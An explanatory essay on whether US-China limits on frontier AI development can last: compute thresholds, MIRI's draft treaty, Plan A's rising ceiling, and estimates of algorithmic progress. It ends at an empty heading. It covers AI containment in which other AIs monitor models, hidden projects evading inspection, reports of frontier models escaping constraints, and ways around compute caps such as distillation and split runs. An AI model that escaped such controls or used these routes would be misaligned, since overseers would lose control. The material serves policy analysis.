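# Whether limits on advanced AI development can last as capabilities grow

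## What arms control for AI would limit, and what makes it stable

Arms control for artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that rival states, above all the United States and China, agree to limit AI development and check each other's compliance. Its supporters worry that AI systems could escape human control, or that one state could use them to gain a decisive advantage over another. The model is the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their arsenals because each could see the other doing the same. But the cost of building an AI system of a given ability falls every year, whereas missiles do not become much easier to build in the years after a treaty. And private companies build the most advanced AI, mostly for civilian customers, with money from investors who expect a return.

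### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its day, is a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The developer's software has the model predict each next token (a word or fragment of a word) across trillions of tokens, and after every batch it adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. In a further stage, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The developer can then run the finished model, which is called inference, as often as it has chips for.

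All of this is arithmetic, and developers can estimate the amount in advance. They count it in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb for the text-prediction stage is six operations per weight per token, so training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 that analysts still use as a unit for comparing stocks of chips, can theoretically do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. One H100 would need some 8,000 years to train this model. A data centre with 30,000 of them would need a little over three months, and the chips alone would draw about 21 megawatts.

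Inference uses the same hardware as training and takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so the cluster that trained this model could afterwards run tens of thousands of copies of it at once. A rule that covers only training therefore leaves much of what the chips can do unrestricted.

Developers also need data, skilled researchers and good algorithms, but a foreign inspector can't reliably count any of these. Someone can email an algorithm across a border, and a trained model's weights are also easy to move. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Chips are much harder to hide because they run by the thousand in buildings with conspicuous power supplies. Very few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced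 AI chips.

Counting chips also gives an inspector an upper bound on training without looking inside any computer. If a country has only 30,000 H100s, it can't have performed more than about 10^27 operations with them in a year. This is why most proposals are based on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, and why many include a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run is illegal, needs a licence or triggers monitoring. Governments fear what a model can do, and the threshold uses FLOP as a proxy for that because they can be counted.

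### Limits for everyone and limits for outsiders

"Arms control" is a loose term. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS of past attempts to restrain weapons, uses it for any agreement by which states control the research, development, production, fielding or use of a weapon. This includes treaties that cap quantities, outright bans, rules about conduct in war, and nonproliferation, which tries to keep the underlying technology away from those who don't yet have it.

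For AI, it helps to separate nonproliferation from other kinds of arms control, because it doesn't restrict the leading country. American chip policy is an example. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the best chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the policy by arguing that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. These controls don't slow American laboratories. An agreement modelled on arms control would bind both American and Chinese developers, and each government would have to show the other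 that its own companies were complying.

Mutual limits and export controls can coexist, since states that had accepted a mutual limit would still want to keep chips from states that hadn't. But a government subject to export controls has some reason to suspect that a proposed mutual limit is another attempt to restrict it, and the two countries whose agreement matters most are currently in that position.

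CNAS's study of the historical record considers both whether states want restraint and whether they can achieve it. The most important factor in whether they want it is military value, since states seldom give up a weapon that offers something no other weapon does. AI looks close to the worst case here. For achieving restraint, the study lists a clear line between what is allowed and what isn't, the practical ability to comply, some way to verify compliance, and a small number of states whose consent is necessary. AI does better on some of these. The United States and China build nearly all the leading models, so an agreement between the two governments would achieve much of what is needed. A limit set in FLOP is also clearer than one on "dangerous AI". Verification is awkward, as it long has been in arms control, because openness that reassures a rival can also reveal a state's military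 weaknesses.

The CNAS study concludes that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available. This objection is weaker against limits on frontier training, which only a handful of organisations can afford, but it gets stronger as the price of training falls.

### Three ways a regime can fail

A regime is stable only as long as its limits cover the dangerous activity, its parties gain by complying, and their governments can sustain it at home.

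A limit can stop covering dangerous systems even if everyone obeys it. Suppose states ban training runs above a tenth of the compute that a dangerous system needs today, and better methods halve the compute it needs every year. After about three years and four months, a developer could build that system in a legal run, and inspectors would find no violations.

A regime can also fail because a party does better by cheating. The fear is a breakout, a secret or sudden advance past the limit that gives one side a lead before the others can respond. Suppose cheating brings a gain G if it succeeds and a loss L if the other parties catch it in time, which happens with probability p. A government that cares only about the expected result will cheat when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so deterrence requires p to be at least G/(G + L). An even chance of timely detection is enough if gain and loss are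 equal, but the chance must be at least 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. Real governments don't calculate like this, and a cautious one might comply even if detection were much less likely. But the formula shows that monitoring good enough to deter cheating for a small gain may be far too weak when the gain is large. It also covers a government that has no wish to cheat but breaks out because it expects its rival to.

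Limits also have to survive domestic politics. They cost companies revenue and delay products that people want, and their benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, which is hard to point to at an election. A new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's bargain. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives a small example. American and Chinese officials held a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Those talks had imposed no limits, whereas a regime that shut down profitable training runs would have to survive the same kind of transition with far more people opposed to it.

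Growing capability strains all three conditions. Better algorithms shrink the training run that inspectors have to catch. More powerful systems make a successful breakout worth more. Countries also forgo more medicines, software and profits, which increases the pressure on their governments to leave. Repairing one condition can damage another. Lowering the threshold restores coverage, for example, but it brings more companies under inspection and so increases domestic opposition to the agreement. Proposals differ on how to handle this. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, has a fixed cap, while Plan A has one that rises. Older treaties faced a slower version of the problem, and CNAS notes that some of them held only until technology or politics changed.

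### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No agreement limits AI development. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a way to warn each other about incidents, and their leaders have made general statements about human control. Neither government has accepted a cap on compute or capability, or given the other any right to inspect.

Before September 2026, the United States and China had only one concrete understanding that touched on AI. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries added two commitments when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits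 and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, but safety researchers use the word more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. The White House said that both countries had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese State Council's version, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has the same two commitments with "AI" in place of "SI". The difference is harmless in a promise to talk, but it would determine what a treaty limiting superintelligence covered.

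The incident channel is still mostly a plan. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that it had found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

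Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI work, alter the balance between them, or provide for enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to start a crisis by mistake. That seems right, since a state could honour all of the September commitments and still train whatever AI systems it liked. Confidence-building measures can still be worth having, and officials who are used to talking may find it easier to negotiate limits later.

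Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" and said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Catherine Thorbecke's December column "The AI arms race has a new front" reported Trump saying afterwards that the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", with no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned on the day of the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation.

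China's official record, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, not a joint position, and doesn't mention guardrails. It also omits an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent described on American television the next day as a major achievement of the trip. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but an oral understanding of this sort restricts how armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to develop more capable systems.

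Signs of concern in Beijing go beyond the summit language. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026). The essay doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but it makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials don't take the danger seriously.

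The newest initiative is British. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails for it:

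- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third item partly resembles verification, but the experts would be checking a company's risk management, not its compliance with a ceiling. No item on the list would stop a training run. Nobody can promise the first at present. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a warning from Britain's own AI Security Institute, which found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

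Britain plans to seek an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the effort needs the United States and China to take part. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again.

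## Two designs: a fixed cap and a rising ceiling

Researchers have worked out what the United States and China might sign in much more detail than diplomats have. The two most detailed proposals are MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, and Plan A. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, sets out Plan A year by year. Under both proposals, the two governments would find each other's AI chips and put them under inspection. MIRI's agreement would use that control to stop general AI from becoming more capable, for decades if necessary. Plan A would let it keep improving at a pace the two governments set together.

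### MIRI's fixed cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Its parties promise not to build superintelligence and not to let anyone build it on their territory. That promise would be hard to enforce by itself, because the text defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector can test for that. The draft therefore adds a presumption that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so in practice compliance depends on a few numerical limits.

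The main limit is a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first let inspectors see all the code and data and estimate the compute it will use. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. Anyone can train below 10^22 FLOP without approval.

A stricter ban, at 10^23 FLOP, applies to post-training, the further training of a finished model, because some models predate the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A treaty can't recall those copies, but it can make them hard to improve substantially by controlling the large number of chips needed to do so.

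The draft therefore requires every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Governments have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find these clusters and bring them into such sites. After that, they update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Companies keep their large data centres and can still run existing models in them. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

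The 16-chip limit supports the FLOP limits because someone with a legal, uninspected cluster could break the ban only very slowly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they would need about two years to reach 10^24 if they ran at full theoretical speed. At the 40% that developers get in practice, it would take about five years.

Many existing models were trained with more compute than the cap allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the earlier example of frontier training, is a hundred times the limit.

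Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. So they set the compute cap at a level where they expect models to be safe with the methods of 2025, and left a margin for better methods. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, better methods would use up each factor of ten between the cap and the danger level in about two years.

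Stopping early also means that governments don't have to police inference. The draft lets people keep running existing models, which is tolerable only if those models aren't dangerous. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, a limit on training can't prevent its use. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then also have to control how people run models, with more invasive inspections. The design is therefore sensitive to delay, because a cap set below the models of 2025 does nothing about models trained between 2025 and the day a treaty takes effect.

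Even a low cap would eventually stop working if research continued, so the draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make violations harder to detect. The team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Under the training rules, developers who train between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique in their code would also be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

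If better methods appear anyway, the treaty allows the cap to be changed. Its technical body evaluates models from the monitored range, which would show whether the same compute was producing more capable models. The body's director-general can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto.

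This seems to handle a sudden discovery well but steady progress poorly. If methods improved threefold a year, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22 within three years to hold capability constant, and either government could block each reduction. The cap can stay roughly where it is only if the research ban works well.

Scher and colleagues believe that the design would be sufficient "if implemented today" (late 2025), but warn that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. They saw early signs of one such change in OpenAI's o-series models. These models get better results by using more compute at inference, which a training cap doesn't count. They also say that the agreement would not be robust if an alternative to deep learning, the technique behind today's models, succeeded with far less compute.

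### Plan A's rising ceiling

Plan A comes from the team best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence from 2030, when companies would otherwise have built it, to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they plausibly would, including by trying to thwart it. The story can show whether the measures fit together, but it isn't evidence that a real president would adopt them.

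According to *Executive summary*, an outline of the plan, the deal starts with developers everywhere halting new training runs while governments negotiate. Countries also declare their computing infrastructure. In the scenario, the halt lasts about six months during 2029, and data centres can keep running existing models.

Meanwhile the United States and China take joint control of the chip supply. They send auditors to the factories and order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. They trace older chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use, and the team expects them to find 98.5% of the total. All these chips go to audited data centres, where monitoring devices let each government see what the other's chips are doing. Alexander says the devices would take one or two years to get ready.

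Training then resumes. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek develop and sell models from the audited data centres, but no model may exceed a set capability ceiling. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate, and people all over the world can use the models. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

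A ceiling on capability is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly what a training run will produce, which is why MIRI's team counted FLOP instead. Plan A reduces this problem because auditors and outside researchers could test a model partway through training. Someone would still have to decide which abilities were too dangerous for the current ceiling, and two rival governments would have to accept that decision.

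The authors also want nearly all AI research to be public, including the code, algorithms and experiments of every leading company. Model weights and some training data would stay inside the data centres. If companies couldn't keep an algorithm to themselves, they would have less reason to race for it, and regulators would no longer depend for technical advice on the companies they regulate. But the authors' very rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to hidden projects, compared with 14% if researchers and auditors had to live on site and couldn't communicate with the outside world. They accept the leak because they think bad regulation is a bigger danger than a hidden project.

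The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Researchers may not yet know how to make such AIs reliably pursue the goals people intend (the alignment problem), so the plan relies mainly on containment. The AIs run in guarded data centres with too little outgoing bandwidth for anyone to smuggle out the model weights quickly. AIs from other companies and countries watch what they do and refer anything suspicious to humans.

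Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs share their goals, governments give the AIs control of things like nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make policy. The development of superintelligence starts soon afterwards. Alexander says the restart is so quick only for the sake of the story, and that he would wait until 2100 if the AIs said they needed that long to be sure.

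### More chips instead of better algorithms

Plan A proposes that most of the improvement under the ceiling come from larger training runs, and that regulators hold back better algorithms. Unlike a chip, which helps only whoever has it, an algorithm helps everyone who learns how it works. This is why a plan to slow AI down would involve building enormous numbers of AI chips.

Suppose a model's capability depends on compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose also that a hidden project scores 1 on this measure and the inspected developers score 400, roughly the ratio of their chips in one branch of the scenario. The two governments now agree to let the inspected developers' score rise a hundredfold, to 40,000. If the increase comes from better algorithms and the hidden project copies them all, its own score rises to 100, a quarter of what the inspected developers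 had at the start. If the increase comes from a hundred times as many chips, the hidden project stays at 1.

Better algorithms also mean that inspectors have to find smaller data centres, whereas adding chips at known sites doesn't. Nobody can withdraw a published idea the way a government can switch off or destroy chips. But the extra chips would speed up a race if the deal collapsed.

Open research fits awkwardly with the plan because, if most new algorithms will leak, regulators must be able to keep companies from discovering many of them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement reports that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, agreed on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation, because transparency won't do enough to remove the incentive.

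Another commenter there doubts that regulators could manage it. In his imagined example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and outside academics notice that the company's model has become subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints to handle. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. He thinks this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. That is a guess, since no one has tried it. But deciding which discoveries companies may use looks much harder than counting chips, and it may be the weakest part of the plan.

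He would prefer to destroy the factories that make advanced chips, and many of the chips themselves, so that a race would take 10 to 20 years to restart. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, though a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more in a world with few other chips. A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce *AI 2040*, suggested another version, in which governments heavily restrict the supply of chips but don't restrict improvements to algorithms. He thinks that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

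### The danger of going too slowly

A longer halt would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but Plan A argues against stopping for fifty years, mainly because the deal would probably collapse first. New START, the last treaty that limited the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. If a halt on AI ended the same way after decades in which nobody had made much use of it, the world would be back in the race it had tried to escape. Plan A therefore aims to get what is needed from the deal within a decade or two.

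Hidden chips set another deadline. The team calculates that a country that had secretly kept 1.5% of its chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from them. Technical progress sets a third deadline, because once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, inspectors would have to look almost everywhere, and rivals that don't trust each other could no longer make a deal. Alexander thinks governments could slow this progress without much sacrifice, but stopping it might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. He also argues that a long delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

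Of these dangers, the paper treats collapse as the most worrying. It estimates about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or becomes much weaker by 2040, and about a 10% chance that a hidden project reaches the level of top human experts undetected by then.

A rising ceiling might make the deal more durable because a country whose cheating is caught in time would lose its share of rapid growth. This raises L, the loss to such a cheat in the deterrence formula given earlier. But a rising ceiling probably also raises G, the gain from successful cheating, because a country that already has AI at the level of top human experts is closer to superintelligence than one that stopped at the models of 2025. The case for moving quickly would be stronger if L could be shown to rise faster than G.

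### What stops, what grows and for how long

| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research towards more capable general AI | All new training for about six months, and later anything above the shared ceiling |
| What keeps growing | Use of existing models, specialised AI such as self-driving cars, and the stock of inspected chips | Chips, the capability of models and the economy, with slower growth in algorithms |
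| Planned length | Until the dangers are under control, possibly decades | About ten years, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |

MIRI's agreement has to last longer. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and admit that keeping the agreement for as long as necessary "may not be practical".

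The 50% estimate for Plan A gives a rough sense of the difficulty. If a deal has an even chance of surviving ten years, and the risk of collapse stays the same each year, it has a one-in-eight chance of surviving thirty. MIRI's agreement could be sturdier than that, since a ban doesn't require two rivals to keep agreeing on how fast to raise a ceiling. It could also be more fragile, because it offers governments less in return for their restraint. Neither team has good evidence on this. A reader who expected an agreement to last fifty years would have much less reason to choose Plan A, and the Plan A team has said that a full shutdown is a serious proposal and might be better.

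The other big disagreement is whether to use highly capable AIs to solve alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI 2040 team, doubts that human researchers could solve it alone in ten years. He thinks a billion trustworthy AIs, working a hundred times faster than people, could plausibly do it in a few years. Plan A's short timetable depends on that help, so its ceiling has to rise far enough to allow AIs that can provide it.

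Scher and colleagues call a plan of this kind "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". They argue that the first AIs as capable as human researchers might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. Those early AIs might also be neither aligned nor controllable. Plan A uses containment to address this last risk, but Kokotajlo doesn't claim that containment makes the plan safe. He puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, and supports it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. MIRI's design avoids that gamble but needs a much more durable treaty.

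### What each design costs

The inspections are cheap by the industry's standards. Plan A estimates that the first monitoring hardware will cost a few billion dollars and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. He says the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year, so a couple of months of ordinary progress would cancel the increase.

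The main drawback of MIRI's agreement is that it would rule out better general models and everything that people might have done with them. The technical body could make exceptions for medical technology and other specialised uses, even above the cap. Scher and colleagues also list losses for companies and financial markets, the risk that inspectors learn secrets, and the end of the American lead in AI. They concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers, but they think the danger of tyranny is greater without an agreement, because a handful of people could end up in control of a superintelligence.

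Plan A also gives up the American lead, but its other drawbacks come mostly from what it permits. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live on a dividend from an economy that roughly doubles every year. Growth that fast could upset the balance between the United States and China even if both obeyed every rule about AI. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start.

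The plan would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. An agreement that began with chips and data centres would then also cover factories and robots, and the American government would have to impose it on private owners. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the scenario makes this look too easy, because a president can't simply order it. Congress controls legislation and spending, and the courts would hear the owners' claims.

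## How technical progress lowers the computing power a dangerous system needs

As training methods improve, a given level of ability takes less compute, so a fixed compute threshold covers fewer dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues expect this to begin before the treaty they propose takes effect. By then, they write, models trained with 10^24 FLOP will be more capable than models trained with that much compute were in 2025, and potentially much more capable. How long a cap keeps covering dangerous systems depends mostly on how fast training methods improve, and published estimates of this differ enormously.

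### Cheaper chips and better methods

A cap set in FLOP limits the number of operations a developer can use, so it becomes less effective as better methods reduce the number needed. Better chips don't weaken the cap in this way, because they make each operation cheaper without changing how many are needed.

Analysts measure hardware progress by comparing how many operations per second chips from different years provide per dollar. The usual estimate is that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. (Alexander's figure of a 30% annual fall in price comes to about 1.4 times.) Cheaper computing lets more people afford a run of 10^24 operations, but it doesn't change what a cap covers, because the run is the same size on any chip.

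Algorithmic progress lets a developer build an equally capable system with less compute. The term is slightly misleading, since the usual measurements also include the effect of better training data.

The effects of the two kinds of progress multiply. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today. If chips improve by a factor of 1.3 each year and nothing else changes, the same run will cost about $270 million in five years. If methods also improve by a factor of three each year, a developer could get the same result for about $1.1 million.

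### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a system that takes 10^26 FLOP this year would take about 3 × 10^25 next year. At the high end it would take less than 2 × 10^24.

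The simplest way to measure how quickly compute requirements fall is to pick a level of ability and compare the training compute of the models that have reached it over time. But many companies don't publish their training compute, and benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, so the trend is often based on a handful of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of the evidence, mentions one such trend that implied a 30,000-fold fall per year. Researchers can also hold compute fixed and measure how much ability rose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did this and found a median gain of about 0.4 units a year on its own capability scale, with estimates ranging from 0.1 to 1.6.

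Other researchers fit a statistical model to data on many AI systems to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. This uses more of the data but needs stronger assumptions. One such model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill criticized that model, arguing that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The survey's author, who worked on the model, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

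Algorithmic progress can also be estimated from prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a study of the falling price of using open models, which estimated progress at about 3 times a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It compares this with a guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, or about 2.8 times a year.

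These estimates are less reliable than their similarity suggests. Most cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and largely miss improvements in post-training, for which companies publish little compute data. This omission probably makes the estimates too low. Developers also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which pushes the estimates up.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. The Epoch AI survey, which tries to include all training, puts the factor at about 10, with an 80% chance of its being between 2 and 50, but describes this as a guess that might change from one day to the next. One comparison supports at least the lower part of that range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3,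 which is several years older, but scores far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

Suppose a dangerous system needs C FLOP today, the cap is K, and better methods divide the compute needed by r every year. After t years the system needs C/r^t. The cap stops covering it when that figure has fallen to K, which gives

t = ln(C/K) / ln(r)

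Nobody knows C. As an illustration, let it be 10^27 FLOP, and let the cap be MIRI's 10^24. Methods then have to improve a thousandfold before a legal run can produce the system. The table shows how many years that takes, both at the current pace of research and if restrictions slow it. At half speed, progress that used to take one year takes two.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Research at full speed | At half speed | At a tenth of the speed |
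|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | 63 years |
| 10 times | 3.0 years | 6.0 years | 30 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 17 years |

Slowing research extends the cap's life much more than lowering the cap does. If the two governments cut the cap tenfold, it would last about two years longer at the slowest of these rates, one year at the middle rate and seven months at the fastest. To double the cap's life by lowering it, they would have to set it at 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the size that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored.

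For the cap in this example to last thirty years, as MIRI's might have to, the compute needed could fall by no more than a factor of 1.26 a year. If it would normally fall threefold a year, restrictions would have to remove about four-fifths of that progress, and if tenfold, nine-tenths. The commenter who thought regulators could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most was discussing Plan A. If MIRI's research ban can do no better, the cap in the example would last six years at the tenfold rate.

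Even without a research ban, a cap gains some time because it stops training runs from growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that growth at about five times a year for the largest models. If methods also improve threefold a year, developers without a cap get the equivalent of a thousand times more compute in about two and a half years. If training runs stay the same size, the same improvement takes 6.3 years, as the table shows.

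### Longer inference and distillation

The formula assumes that a model's abilities depend on the compute and methods used to train it. Developers have at least two ways to get more ability out of a training run that the limits allow.

One way to get more out of a trained model is to use more compute at inference. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better on hard problems if it can write more steps or make several attempts. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^19 operations to make a hundred attempts at a problem, each a million tokens long. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside declared sites, could do that in about an hour at 40% of their theoretical speed. It might take several times longer in practice, but none of this computation would count toward a limit on training.

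How much ability this adds is hard to isolate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress from around the time reasoning models appeared, but companies had made several changes within a few months, including using more inference compute and doing much more reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a grader scores the model's attempts. An index that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet o3 scored 149 for overall capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference, and a cap would miss that stage if it covered only pretraining rather than all training.

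Barnett points out that if inference becomes dangerous only in very large amounts, dangerous inference may be possible only in big data centres that inspectors already watch. This offers some reassurance about thousands of AI copies doing research together, but less about a single hard question whose answer is dangerous.

Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model doesn't have to learn everything from raw text, so its own training run can be much smaller. The Epoch AI survey cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. In the erosion formula, a thirtyfold reduction equals about three years of progress at the threefold rate. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, though, and the reduction may be different for a frontier model.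 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distillation among the ways around compute thresholds, along with fine-tuning and splitting a run between sites.

Under MIRI's agreement, people could still run models much larger than the cap allows anyone to train, and use them as teachers. Rules could close part of this gap by also counting the teacher's operations toward the cap. A teacher with a trillion weights uses about 2 × 10^24 operations to write a trillion tokens of training text, which is already twice the cap. Distillation is also better at spreading existing abilities than at creating new ones, so it would do limited harm if every existing model were safe, but a great deal if someone had already trained a dangerous one.

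### The newest evidence on pace

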